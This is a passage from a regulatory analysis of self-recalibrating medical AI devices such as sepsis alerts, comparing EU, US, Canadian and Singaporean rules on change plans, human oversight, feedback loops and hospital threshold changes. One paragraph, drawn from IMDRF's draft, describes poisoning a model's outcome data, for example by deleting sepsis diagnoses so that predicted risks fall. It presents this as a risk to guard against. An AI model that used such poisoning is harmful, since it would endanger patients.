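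Judging by other items in the questionnaire, an assessor would check whether the manufacturer has defined operational limits, such as maximum doses, and how it ensures the system stays within them. The assessor would also check whether the clinical benefit outweighs the additional risks of AI methods compared with conventional methods for the same use. An assessor could easily extend that comparison to the same alert with corrections that a person releases. The manufacturer might then struggle to show that automation adds much benefit. In the lung transplant study, yearly corrections achieved 96% of the improvement that quarterly ones did.

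The associations promised a comprehensive revision of the questionnaire to take account of the AI Act. In June 2026 the questionnaire's web page (Team-NB, 2024) still offered version 1, so the November 2024 wording appears to be the latest. Team-NB adopted a second version of its separate position paper on the Act, *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), in April 2025.

### Why a voluntary position has practical force

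Team-NB and IG-NB disclaim any "mandatory application" of their questionnaire, and certification is still decided case by case. A manufacturer may argue that its device deserves a certificate, but it has to convince one of the organisations these associations represent.

A manufacturer has limited opportunity to shop around for a lenient notified body. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), its plan to reform device law, counts 51 notified bodies under the MDR and notes that most are private, for-profit companies. They compete for customers, which could tempt one to be more lenient. But the MDR bars a manufacturer from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires it to tell the next one about any earlier refusal.

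Notified bodies also risk more by approving a self-updating device than by refusing it. Hogan Lovells attributes their strictness partly to the liability risks from EU Court of Justice judgments. In the best-known case, about defective breast implants made by the French company PIP, the Court held in 2017 that national law determines when patients can claim damages from a notified body that failed in its duties.

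If a self-updating alert stopped flagging patients who then died of sepsis, their families' lawyers would ask why the notified body had allowed changes it hadn't examined. Patients are much less likely to sue over an update that never happened, even if it might have helped them. National authorities can also restrict or withdraw a notified body's designation, which would cost it far more than the fee for certifying one device.

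The joint position is good evidence of how notified bodies approach these devices, but it doesn't show how often they refuse certification. It includes no figures on applications or refusals, and some manufacturers have probably read it and never applied.

### The AI Act's exemption for planned changes

The AI Act is more accommodating. It treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, which is the case for every device in class IIa or above. Devices that hospitals make for their own use are outside this category. Under Article 43(3), the notified body checks the Act's requirements during the ordinary device assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't need a separate procedure.

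Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the manufacturer determined them in advance, the initial assessment covered them, and the technical documentation describes them. The documentation must also explain the technical means of keeping the system compliant.

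The preamble to the Act describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so the exception clearly covers automatic updates. This wording is more permissive than the FDA's commitment to "consider" them, but less detailed. The FDA lists what a plan should contain, whereas the Act doesn't specify how narrowly a manufacturer must define a change for it to count as predetermined. Surely "the intercept may move by up to 0.5, according to this formula" would qualify and "the model will improve with experience" would not.

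The simplest models may not qualify for the exception. It applies only to AI systems, and Commission guidelines from 2025 appear to exclude some software based on ordinary logistic regression from the Act's definition of an AI system. The manufacturer of a recalibrated regression formula might therefore have to rely on device law alone, even though the formula is easier to validate than a neural network.

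### Can guidance carry the exemption into device law?

The MDR has no exception like the one in Article 43(4) of the AI Act, so a correction could be exempt from reassessment under the AI Act and still need the notified body's approval under section 4.10.

Two official groups have tried to close this gap. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) consists of representatives of all the member states and is chaired by the Commission. The Artificial Intelligence Board is its counterpart for the AI Act. In June 2025 they endorsed a joint document, MDCG 2025-6. According to MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), a predetermined change is not a substantial modification under the AI Act, and "therefore" it should not count as a change to the certified device under section 4.10.

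The conclusion doesn't follow as easily as that word suggests. The same document calls substantial modification "an autonomous concept" of the AI Act, which is a reason not to use it to interpret another law. It also states that manufacturers' devices must comply fully with both laws. An exemption from one law's procedure normally leaves the other's in place.

A better argument for the same result relies on the wording of section 4.10, which concerns changes to the *approved* device. If the notified body has examined an updating rule, its limits and the tests behind it, then it approved a device that recalibrates itself within those limits. A correction that follows the rule doesn't change that device, just as an insulin pump stays the same device when it alters a dose. This argument doesn't depend on the AI Act, and it fits the exception that notified bodies allow for devices that stay within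 their validated scope.

The purpose of Article 43 supports the same conclusion. The notified body assesses compliance with the AI Act and device law in one procedure. If a manufacturer had to return to it under device law for every change that the AI Act exempts, the exemption would achieve almost nothing.

These are good arguments, but notified bodies don't have to accept them. The joint document states that it isn't legally binding, that it doesn't represent the Commission's official position, and that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Hogan Lovells welcomes the MDCG's reading but doubts that every notified body will follow it. If a notified body followed the reading and it later turned out to be wrong, the body could be accused of failing to assess changes that section 4.10 required it to assess.

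The guidance also gives notified bodies little practical detail. The MDCG asks manufacturers to specify the changes clearly, describe the performance they expect at the start, and include mechanisms for validating and managing what happens later. For more detail, it refers to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's work on predetermined change control plans, which will probably form the basis of future EU guidance. Hogan Lovells expects the exemption to cover only gradual changes that leave the device's function and intended use substantially the same. Correcting an intercept and slope would fit that description well, but retraining that adds new predictors would be much harder to fit.

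Manufacturers can still report changes that are exempt from approval. For devices that continue to learn, the MDCG expects manufacturers to communicate updates to users, patients and notified bodies where necessary. A notified body could therefore ask for regular reports on corrections it didn't have to approve, which might make it more willing to certify the device.

### Does human oversight mean approving every update?

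Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. These requirements do not include a duty to approve changes to the model.

Article 14 generally prohibits users of remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, from acting on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. The article contains no comparable rule for medical devices, or for updates to any kind of system.

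The MDCG's guidance supports this interpretation. Under the guidance, oversight should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of its use, and the system should have built-in limits that it can't override itself. The guidance also gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical robot, which should be designed so that a person can't endanger the patient by intervening at a critical point in the operation.

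The AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve each recalibration, but it does require effective oversight, which is difficult if only bedside staff provide it. They can ignore a false alert, but they have no output to question when an alert is missing, as in the septic shock example, where recalibration switched the alert off.

Someone overseeing an updating rule has to monitor the number of alerts and confirmed cases across the whole hospital, and be able to freeze the updates or restore an earlier setting. Article 14 gives a notified body good grounds to require this. Unlike in scheduled recalibration, this oversight could take place after each correction had gone live.

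### What the AI Act requires about feedback loops

Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for future operations, and to mitigate any feedback loops that remain. Neither the MDR nor the FDA's guidance on change plans has a rule this explicit.

Article 15's wording is a little awkward to apply to medicine. In the septic shock example, the model's first predictions were correct, so a manufacturer might claim that no biased output started the loop. But the next prediction, of 10%, was badly wrong as an estimate of what would happen without treatment, and it determined who got treated. A notified body could therefore reasonably conclude that Article 15 applies.

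What "as far as possible" requires is less clear. The Act doesn't specify whether a manufacturer should withhold the score from some patients, harming their health, or rely on an untestable estimate of the treatment's effect. For a model that guides treatment, the manufacturer may find this harder to settle with a notified body than who approves the updates.

### Why the exemption has to wait until August 2028

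The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional deal on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reported that the deal kept AI devices in the high-risk category. The coming revision of device law would have to deal with its overlap with the AI Act.

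The Council adopted the deal on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Cooley reports that it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July. The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

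Manufacturers have another year before they must comply with Articles 14 and 15, but the exemption in Article 43(4) was postponed too. It covers only high-risk AI systems, and under MDCG guidance, AI devices don't belong to that category until the relevant part of the Act applies to them. A manufacturer seeking a certificate in December 2026 can cite Article 43(4) as a sign of what legislators want, but can't rely on it as a rule in force. The manufacturer can already argue that a correction doesn't change the approved device.

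Devices sold before August 2028 may stay outside the new rules for longer. The rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes substantially after that date, and COBALT, another law firm, points out that the regulation doesn't define "substantial". If each recalibration counts as part of the original design, a self-updating device might never come under Article 15's rule on feedback loops, even though the rule addresses this kind of product. The advantage would be limited, however, because European product law applies the date to each individual product rather than to the model range, so copies supplied after August 2028 would have to comply.

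According to CMS, the Omnibus also allows the EU to limit the AI Act's application where a product law already contains equivalent AI requirements. At present this could do little for medical devices. The MDCG acknowledges that the device regulations don't explicitly address risks specific to AI, so they offer no real equivalent to Article 15.

### The Commission's proposed change control plans

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform that would put change plans into device law itself. Notified bodies would have to distinguish changes a manufacturer can make without telling them, changes it must report but can make without waiting for approval, and changes that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would agree on a predetermined change control plan.

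This would supply the legal basis that the MDCG's interpretation lacks. A notified body could cite the regulation when it agreed to a plan, which should reduce its fear of liability. The arrangement would resemble the American one, except that a private company, rather than a government agency, would agree to the plan. But the words "where appropriate" would let notified bodies keep refusing plans for automatic updates. The Commission's summary of the provision doesn't mention automatic changes.

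Several other parts of the proposal would help a manufacturer that wanted to try:

- Notified bodies would have to offer discussions before and after an application, so a company could ask about an updating rule before it had built the product around it.
- The national authority responsible for a notified body would decide disputes between that body and a manufacturer.
- Member states and the Commission could set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test innovative devices or regulatory approaches under strict oversight.
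- Some software would move to a lower risk class, where notified bodies examine fewer individual devices.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would keep the repeatability requirement in section 17.1 of Annex I and the rule on new device identifiers for modified software. They would rewrite section 17.4, which covers hardware and IT security.

The Commission also wants to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, which would largely undo what the Omnibus deal preserved. Products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, hardly any of the Act applies directly, and their own laws have to incorporate its requirements. After the move, the Commission could write AI rules for devices that take account of those requirements, including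 the ones on human oversight and feedback loops. It would not have to take account of the exemption in Article 43(4), which is in a different part of the Act. Manufacturers would then depend entirely on the new change control plans.

The proposal becomes law only if the Parliament and the Council both adopt it, and until then section 4.10 applies as it stands. Interested groups were still trying to influence the text in spring 2026. In April, Team-NB (2026) responded with a chapter on safety concerns and suggested a system that would reward manufacturers for good compliance. In May, MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, supported simpler rules but still counted notified bodies' approval of substantial changes as a safeguard. If manufacturers accept that principle, the remaining dispute is over which changes are substantial and whether a notified body can approve a range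 of them in advance.

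## Where do other countries draw the line?

Canada and Singapore, like the United States and the European Union, have no general ban on medical software that updates itself. In both countries, a manufacturer can agree some changes with the regulator in advance, and Health Canada's list of who may make these changes includes the software itself. An international forum of regulators has created a common template for such plans. Each country can still refuse them under the template, so permission in one market doesn't carry over to another.

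### Canada judges a change by its effect

In Canada, a manufacturer needs an amended licence before it makes a "significant change" to a device in the two highest of four risk classes, III and IV. Health Canada's *Draft guidance on how to interpret ‘significant change’ of a medical device* gives the example of a skin cancer app whose manufacturer updates the model's parameters and plans to send the new version to users automatically. Health Canada calls this change significant because it affects the app's sensitivity and specificity, and does not give the automatic delivery as a reason.

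Changes made "solely to return the system into specification" are usually exempt. Recalibration may qualify, unless it also affects the performance the device needs for its intended use or alters a risk that could cause significant harm. The intercept correction that cut the sepsis alert's sensitivity from 80% to 65% would therefore almost certainly need an amended licence.

Suppose the manufacturer lowered the alert threshold from 7.7% to a corrected risk of 3.1% at the same time. The alert would fire for exactly the same patients as before, and only the displayed risks would change. The manufacturer could plausibly argue that it had merely restored the calibration Health Canada authorised. That argument requires the authorised specification to include a standard for calibration, not just sensitivity and specificity. It is also weaker if doctors act on the displayed risk as well as the alert.

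Relying on the exemption has become riskier. NSF, a testing and certification organisation, reports in its bulletin *New Health Canada Guidance Documents for Medical Devices Published (March/April 2026)* (2026) that Health Canada interprets "significant change" more strictly in its spring 2026 guidance, particularly for software and performance. Changes that manufacturers used to consider minor may now need a formal application.

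### What a Canadian change plan can include

In Canada, as in the United States, the safer route is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Under Health Canada's *Draft guidance* (2023) on machine-learning devices, a change that follows an authorised plan doesn't need a licence amendment. The agency published the final guidance in February 2025 and included it again in the 2026 package. NSF describes the plan as a central element of that package. According to RAPS, an official said that Health Canada is accepting such plans.

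Health Canada's 2023 draft ties these plans to known risks. Its example is a model that loses performance over time because its input data have changed, or because the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has. Recalibration against drift is therefore very close to what Health Canada had in mind, and a manufacturer could readily include it in a plan. The FDA's first example, by contrast, is a manufacturer that wants fewer false alarms.

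For each planned change, the draft asks the manufacturer to describe:

- the trigger, such as a performance threshold or a set interval
- who will make the change, which may be the manufacturer, a clinician, a patient or "automatically by the software"
- whether it applies to all devices or varies by clinic or patient
- how often it will happen, and its effect on inputs, outputs and performance

The plan also sets limits on the device's performance over time. It covers tests before each update, monitoring afterwards, a history of the changes made under the plan, and a way to roll them back.

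So a Canadian manufacturer can ask for permission to let software release its own corrections, but Health Canada's draft uses the words "automatically by the software" only in a list of examples. Its section on PCCPs doesn't specify any additional evidence for automatic release, whereas the FDA warns that automatic release adds complexity. Health Canada discourages manufacturers less than the FDA does, but gives them less idea of what would satisfy a reviewer.

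Some of the draft's general requirements are relevant to calibration. Health Canada wants data that adequately represent Canada's population and clinical practice. It also suggests that applicants compare the prevalence of the condition in their datasets with its prevalence among the intended patients, and justify the operating point on clinical and risk-based grounds. If software moved the operating point, the manufacturer would presumably have to justify the rule for moving it.

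Meeting the first requirement could slow the updates. If a manufacturer's Canadian hospitals recorded 20 sepsis cases a month, the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected cases, based on one month's data, would run from 35% below the estimate to 55% above it. Adding data from hospitals abroad would narrow the interval, but the manufacturer would have to show that those patients resembled Canadian ones.

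### How Canada avoided a new law

Health Canada first considered a regulatory sandbox in which adaptive devices could update their models without repeated authorisations. The Centre for Regulatory Innovation's *Adaptive machine learning-enabled medical devices*, a Canadian government summary, describes preparatory work for it between November 2022 and March 2023. At the time, each algorithm update required a new submission.

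The project drafted guidance and began the process of adding adaptive devices to the legal schedule that the sandbox needed. It also found that Health Canada might be able to oversee these devices by reinterpreting the existing regulations. The project led to the February 2025 guidance.

The Canadian solution has a legal weakness, because guidance doesn't have the force of law. European guidance has the same weakness, but it matters more there because independent notified bodies decide whether to follow the guidance. In Canada, the agency that wrote the guidance also decides on the licences, so a manufacturer is much less likely to find that the people assessing its device read the rules differently.

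Canada also has a tool that suits self-updating software unusually well. Since 1 January 2026, the health minister has been able to impose or amend binding terms and conditions on a device licence at any point in the device's life. NSF lists post-market studies and long-term follow-up as typical conditions, and RAPS reports that regulators already require monitoring of some higher-risk devices to check that the data apply to the broader Canadian population.

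Feedback loops may take months to appear, so a plan that looked sound at licensing could turn out badly. Health Canada could then require a study of how treatment is affecting the outcome data, without waiting for the manufacturer to file a change. But it might not ask for one, because the draft's list of risks includes changes in disease incidence and clinical practice but not feedback loops.

### Singapore asks about continuous learning at registration

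Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) regulates AI devices on much the same principles as other medical software. HSA's *Regulatory Guidelines for Software Medical Devices* (2022) also require manufacturers of AI devices to address matters such as continuous learning, the level of human intervention, and retraining. HSA's *Current Regulatory Approaches for AI Medical Devices in Singapore* (2022) lists separate considerations for continuously learning devices. HSA would be unlikely to do this if it refused to register such devices.

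Retraining must take place under a quality management system based on ISO 13485, the same standard that the FDA adopted in 2026. This puts the manufacturer in charge of the learning process even if the software runs it. According to RegDesk, a regulatory software company, the manufacturer must also notify HSA if retraining changes the device's original specifications. As in Canada, a lot therefore depends on how the manufacturer wrote those specifications. A range of permitted intercepts allows corrections that a single fixed value would not.

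HSA's rules for laboratory equipment suggest how it treats small numerical corrections. A software change that adjusts an analyser's calibration counts as a "technical" change in the two highest risk classes, C and D, and as a notification in class B. Fixing an inadvertent software error to bring the system back to specification is only a notification in every class. Calibrating an analyser differs from recalibrating a risk model, but both can shift every patient's result at once, and HSA doesn't treat the analyser change as routine maintenance.

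Machine-learning devices now have their own rules. HSA's July 2026 guidance on change notifications includes a flowchart for them, alongside those for other software (HSA, 2026).

Singapore also has an optional route for planned changes, the Change Management Program. HSA proposed it in August 2024 because its existing framework might not suit software that evolves rapidly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. HSA's *Consultation on Guidance on Change Management Program (CMP) for SaMD* (2024) introduced "pre-specified changes" and built the programme into both new product registration and the notification of later changes. HSA has since finalised the guidance and run a pilot, which it announced in *Pilot run*.

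The programme is for "software as a medical device", meaning software that is a device in its own right. A sepsis alert running on a hospital's computers could qualify. The same model built into a bedside monitor would probably have to use the ordinary notification process, although the clinical risk is the same. In Canada, a machine-learning device can have a change plan whether its software stands alone or is built into equipment.

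### Five principles and an international template

The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom began to align their approaches before most of these national documents were final. On 24 October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published five principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to *Medical devices updates*, a bulletin from the law firm Smart & Biggar. A plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based and transparent, and it should take account of the product's whole life cycle. The principles do not themselves authorise any change.

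A rule that lets an intercept move by up to 0.5 in either direction is clearly focused and bounded. Frequent updates make transparency harder, because users should know how the device performs before and after each change. For a nightly correction, the manufacturer would have to explain the rule and its range instead.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) in August 2026. It adopts the same five principles and the three-part structure that the FDA uses, and applies them to all medical device software, with or without AI. Before finalizing the text, IMDRF held a public consultation on a template for change plans from October to December 2025 and received 143 comments from 10 stakeholders, according to IMDRF (2026).

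The template has manufacturers state whether they will implement a change automatically, manually or with a mix of the two. It recommends acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. IMDRF also considers these plans an efficient way to handle changes that a manufacturer makes repeatedly, and recalibration is among the clearest examples of such a change.

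But the template has no legal force, and it doesn't define which types of change are acceptable. IMDRF notes that some jurisdictions may not accept PCCPs at all, and that some may not allow changes limited to a single hospital or patient. Countries also differ on whether a manufacturer can make minor revisions to an authorised plan without seeking approval again.

The shared wording in these documents is good evidence that three influential regulators agree, but much weaker evidence about other regulators. According to AgencyIQ's *MHRA, FDA and Health Canada offer “guiding principles” for predetermined change control*, officials from Health Canada and the FDA chaired IMDRF's AI group when the joint principles appeared, and the MHRA was a member. IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026) shows that by March 2026 the chairs came from the FDA and the MHRA.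 A different IMDRF group wrote the template, but the template cites the joint principles as a reference.

### The 2026 draft on the AI life cycle

IMDRF's AI group has also drafted a technical framework, dated 7 April 2026, that covers the whole life of an AI device. The draft discusses "self-implementing updates" and suggests that manufacturers tell users how these updates work and which parameters or objectives guide them.

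In its draft, IMDRF considers it critical to verify the safety of each update to a self-adapting model before the update takes effect. It doesn't specify that a person must do this. The draft mentions human oversight in connection with the checks after an update, so it could allow a device that tests its own corrections and has people review them later. Regulatory approval would still be needed, and the draft extends that requirement to site-specific adjustments.

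One of IMDRF's concerns is data poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts the data a model learns from. The manufacturer may mistake the damage for natural drift. A self-recalibrating model is an easy target because an attacker who can alter outcome records doesn't need access to the model. Deleting half the sepsis diagnoses would lower every patient's predicted risk, just as the interface fault did. Among other precautions, IMDRF suggests limiting updates to batches, which is a reason to prefer scheduled corrections even when continuous ones would be statistically sound.

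The draft also distinguishes two ways of fitting a device to a hospital: customisation, which means choosing settings from a range the manufacturer has already validated, and localisation, which means retraining the model on local data. Automatic recalibration has features of both, because local outcomes determine the new intercept but the manufacturer can validate the whole range of intercepts beforehand. Manufacturers have a reason to present the function as customisation, because IMDRF expects much more elaborate monitoring for adaptable devices, including surveillance of the learning process itself. A reviewer might reasonably object that the danger lies in the local data, regardless of the range the manufacturer has validated.

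The draft follows the European AI Act almost word for word on feedback loops, but it is less helpful on calibration. IMDRF names poor calibration as a risk when a device is used in a different setting from the one where it was validated, but its list of common performance measures includes no measure of calibration alone. The list includes F1, the measure that failed both criteria Van Calster and colleagues applied. The list only gives examples, but a manufacturer that relied on it could monitor a model carefully and still miss the problem that recalibration is meant to fix.

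### Selling one model in several countries

A manufacturer that sells in several countries has to decide whether to apply one correction to its model everywhere or a separate one in each country. Suppose it sells the sepsis alert in two countries with equal numbers of patients, and prevalence is 5% in the first and 2% in the second. A single correction based on the pooled data would assume a prevalence of 3.5% and lower every patient's log-odds by 0.37. A patient whose original score was 20% would then get 14.7% in either country. The correct scores are 20% in the first country and 8.8% in the second, so the pooled correction would introduce an error in the first and leave a large one in the second.

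Separate corrections are clinically better but harder to get authorised, because they count as local changes, which regulators in some countries may not allow. A manufacturer could therefore have permission to use only the worse of the two methods.

The definition of a reportable change also varies. Canada exempts changes that restore a device to specification. The European rule has no exact equivalent and covers any change that could affect safety or performance, so the same correction might need no filing in one country and a formal review in another. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, propose that the United States and the European Union agree on a shared list of permissible changes. The list would separate calibration-only updates, retraining within a fixed architecture and changes to the architecture, each with its own testing and notification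 requirements.

A shared list would save manufacturers from repeating many of the same arguments. But sorting changes by technique could lead regulators to treat every recalibration as minor, even though correcting an intercept can turn off an alert for patients who need it. Canada's approach, which looks at the effect on sensitivity and specificity, is safer. Regulators could combine the two, for example by giving calibration-only updates a lighter procedure as long as the alert's performance stayed within agreed limits.

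Some regulators rely on a foreign authority's assessment instead of repeating it. This creates a further complication when the foreign authority approved a device with a change plan and the relying country doesn't accept such plans. The two countries start with the same product but have different versions after the first update. IMDRF leaves it to manufacturers to sort out these differences and, in places where they certify their own devices, to check that a plan is compatible with the rules.

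The most practical design is probably a single updating program with a final step that varies by country. The software would monitor calibration and prepare corrections everywhere, but release them automatically only where the regulator had authorised it. Elsewhere, it would hold them for a person or the regulator to decide. The manufacturer would need separate version records and labelling for each market.

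The simpler alternative is to release every correction worldwide on the slowest country's schedule. This does little harm when drift is slow, but after a sudden change, patients in every market would wait for the slowest approval. Either way, IMDRF suggests that a company worried about delaying its launch can submit the change plan with its first modification instead of with the original application.

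None of the four jurisdictions below prohibits fully automatic recalibration outright. "Case by case" means a regulator or notified body has to agree to it for the particular product, and "silent" means the law doesn't address it.

| Jurisdiction | May the model change without fresh approval? | May software release the change without human review? | What must be agreed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
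| United States | Case by case for significant changes | Case by case; the FDA "will consider" it | A PCCP |
| European Union | Silent on planned changes in current device law; notified bodies decide case by case | Case by case, within validated limits | The updating rule, its limits and the supporting tests |
| Canada | Case by case for significant changes; usually yes if the change only restores the specification | Case by case; the 2023 draft lists it as an option | A PCCP with triggers, performance limits, tests and rollback |
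| Singapore | Case by case, with an optional route for pre-specified changes | Case by case; applicants must address continuous learning and human intervention | The device's specifications and, on the optional route, the pre-specified changes |

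## May a hospital adjust the threshold itself?

A hospital may usually choose any threshold within the range the manufacturer has validated. If it chooses one outside that range, or corrects the model's risk estimates with its own method, it may take on a manufacturer's legal duties. A hospital that builds its own model is regulated more lightly than a company selling the same software. In the European Union, no notified body examines such a model, and in the United States, hospitals generally run their own models without seeking the FDA's permission.

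### Choosing from the manufacturer's range

Moving the threshold within a validated range doesn't change the device, because the manufacturer has already tested every setting. But the move can still change patients' care a great deal. Suppose the maker of the imaginary hospital's sepsis alert has validated thresholds from 5% to 12% on the original risk scores, and prevalence has since fallen to 2%, or 200 septic patients a month among 10,000. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the hospital would see the following results.

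| Alert fires at | Septic patients missed | False alerts | Within the validated range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29 | 1,413 | Yes |
| 7.7% (factory setting) | 40 | 980 | Yes |
| 12% | 54 | 642 | Yes |
| 24% | 83 | 279 | No |

Raising the threshold from 5% to 12% nearly doubles the number of missed cases, yet a hospital can do it without notifying a regulator. A manufacturer making the same change for all its customers might need a new submission.

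This freedom assumes that a person chooses the threshold. If the hospital's programmers wrote a script that reset it every night from recent outcomes, nobody would have tested the script, even though the manufacturer had tested every setting it chose. The script could respond to missing diagnoses or to the effects of treatment in all the ways described earlier. A regulator could reasonably treat it as separate medical software made by the hospital.

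### A sepsis alert in Michigan

Choosing a threshold locally can't fix a model that ranks patients badly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, a university health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

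The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and 1,709 septic patients never triggered an alert. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. Lowering the threshold would have caught more septic patients but added many false alerts, because the AUROC was only 0.63. If scores for patients with and without sepsis followed bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the septic patients would have meant flagging about two thirds of all stays, with roughly one alert in twelve correct. Correcting the intercept and slope would not have helped either, because it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

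The hospital could usefully measure the alert's performance on its own patients. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

### Going outside the range

After the fall in prevalence, a hospital would need a threshold of 24%, twice the top of the validated range, for three in ten alerts to be correct. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 chapter in the RAPS handbook, classifies a deliberate change beyond the manufacturer's limits as misuse. If the change is significant, the hospital takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities.

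Under EU law, anyone who changes an existing device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. RAPS notes an exception for adapting a device to an individual patient without changing its purpose, but this exception does not cover a threshold set for a whole hospital.

The hospital might reply that it has only used the software, not modified it, especially if the settings screen accepts 24%. Under the MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), national law governs a professional's use of a device outside its intended purpose, while an institution that changes the purpose comes under the rules on hospital-made devices. Setting a sepsis alert to 24% fits neither case well, because it is still a sepsis alert. The better argument for calling the change a modification is that sensitivity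 would be 59%, when the manufacturer had shown at least 73% at every permitted setting.

As a workaround, the hospital could leave the alert threshold at 12% and program its paging system to pass on only alerts with a score above 24%. Nurses would get the same pages as if the threshold itself had been raised to 24%. But the MDCG counts combining a device with another product as manufacturing if the combination creates a new device, so the hospital might still count as a manufacturer.

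American quality rules similarly define a "remanufacturer" as anyone whose work on a finished device significantly changes its performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. A hospital that forced the alert threshold up to 24% might fit that definition.

### Recalibrating a purchased model

Whether a hospital may adjust the threshold depends on whose method it follows. RAPS describes a hospital that starts recording two extra blood markers of infection, procalcitonin and IL-6. The manufacturer has already shown that both work as inputs and has written a protocol for adding them. The hospital can retrain its local copy of a sepsis model under that protocol, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the device. If the hospital ignores the protocol, responsibility can shift to the hospital.

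Two adjustments that produce the same alerts can have different legal results. Suppose prevalence had fallen only to 3.5%. The hospital could lower every patient's log-odds by 0.37 and keep the alert threshold at 7.7%, or it could leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to about 11%. Both options flag the same patients. Raising the threshold is a permitted setting, while lowering the scores changes the model's output and may make the hospital a manufacturer. But if the hospital only raises the threshold, the model will still show a 20% risk for a patient whose real risk is 14.7%. A hospital that wants to avoid a manufacturer's duties therefore has a reason to correct its alerts and leave the probabilities wrong.

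The AI Act's high-risk rules will also apply to medical devices from August 2028. The Act calls the party responsible for a system its "provider", which the MDCG (2025) equates with the manufacturer of a medical device. An organisation that uses the system is a "deployer". Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards.

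The words "still high-risk" matter for hospitals because devices they make for their own use don't count as high-risk. Under a literal reading, a hospital that modified a purchased alert and ran it under the in-house exemption would take the alert out of the high-risk category, while a neighbouring hospital that used the product as supplied would stay under the high-risk rules. Legislators can hardly have intended that. The MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board have promised further guidance on in-house AI because of its "inherent possible risks".

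### The European exemption for hospital-made devices

Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation frees devices made and used within a health institution from most of the regulation. Medical software that a hospital develops for its own staff is one of the MDCG's examples. The hospital has to meet several conditions:

- It makes and uses the device only within its own legal entity, and not on an industrial scale.
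- It works under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It documents the design, manufacturing process, performance and intended purpose in enough detail for the national authority to check them, and answers the authority's questions.
- It publishes a declaration that the device meets the general safety and performance requirements, or explains which ones it doesn't fully meet.
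- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.

The third condition is the hardest to meet if companies already sell sepsis alerts. The MDCG excludes devices made purely for economic reasons, but it accepts that patients may need a particular level of performance. A hospital could therefore argue that the commercial alerts are badly calibrated for its population, though it would need local data to support this. If an equivalent commercial device that meets the patients' needs later becomes available, the hospital should start moving to it. A manufacturer might provide such a device by offering good local recalibration.

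The law also lets hospitals share a model only if they belong to the same legal entity. Several hospitals under one organisation may qualify, but independent hospitals don't, even if they are on the same street and have very similar patients.

A hospital that meets the conditions can update a model much more easily than a company can. The repeatability requirement still applies, because it is one of the general safety and performance requirements, but there is no certificate, so no notified body has to approve changes. The MDCG asks hospitals to evaluate and document "critical changes", and an authority can ask for a description of past modifications and for data on how the device has performed in routine use. RAPS takes the stricter view that the hospital must decide whether each change is significant and, if so, carry out a new conformity assessment itself before clinical use.

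Neither source requires a person to approve every correction. A hospital could examine an updating rule once, document its limits and tests, and let the software apply it each night. In principle, this is the easiest legal route to automatic recalibration in Europe, although member states may restrict in-house devices or require hospitals to report changes. It also avoids the AI Act's rule on feedback loops, which covers only high-risk systems, even though a hospital's own model is just as prone to them as a commercial one.

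### Decision support outside American device law

Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exclusion, explains the four conditions that the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
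- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

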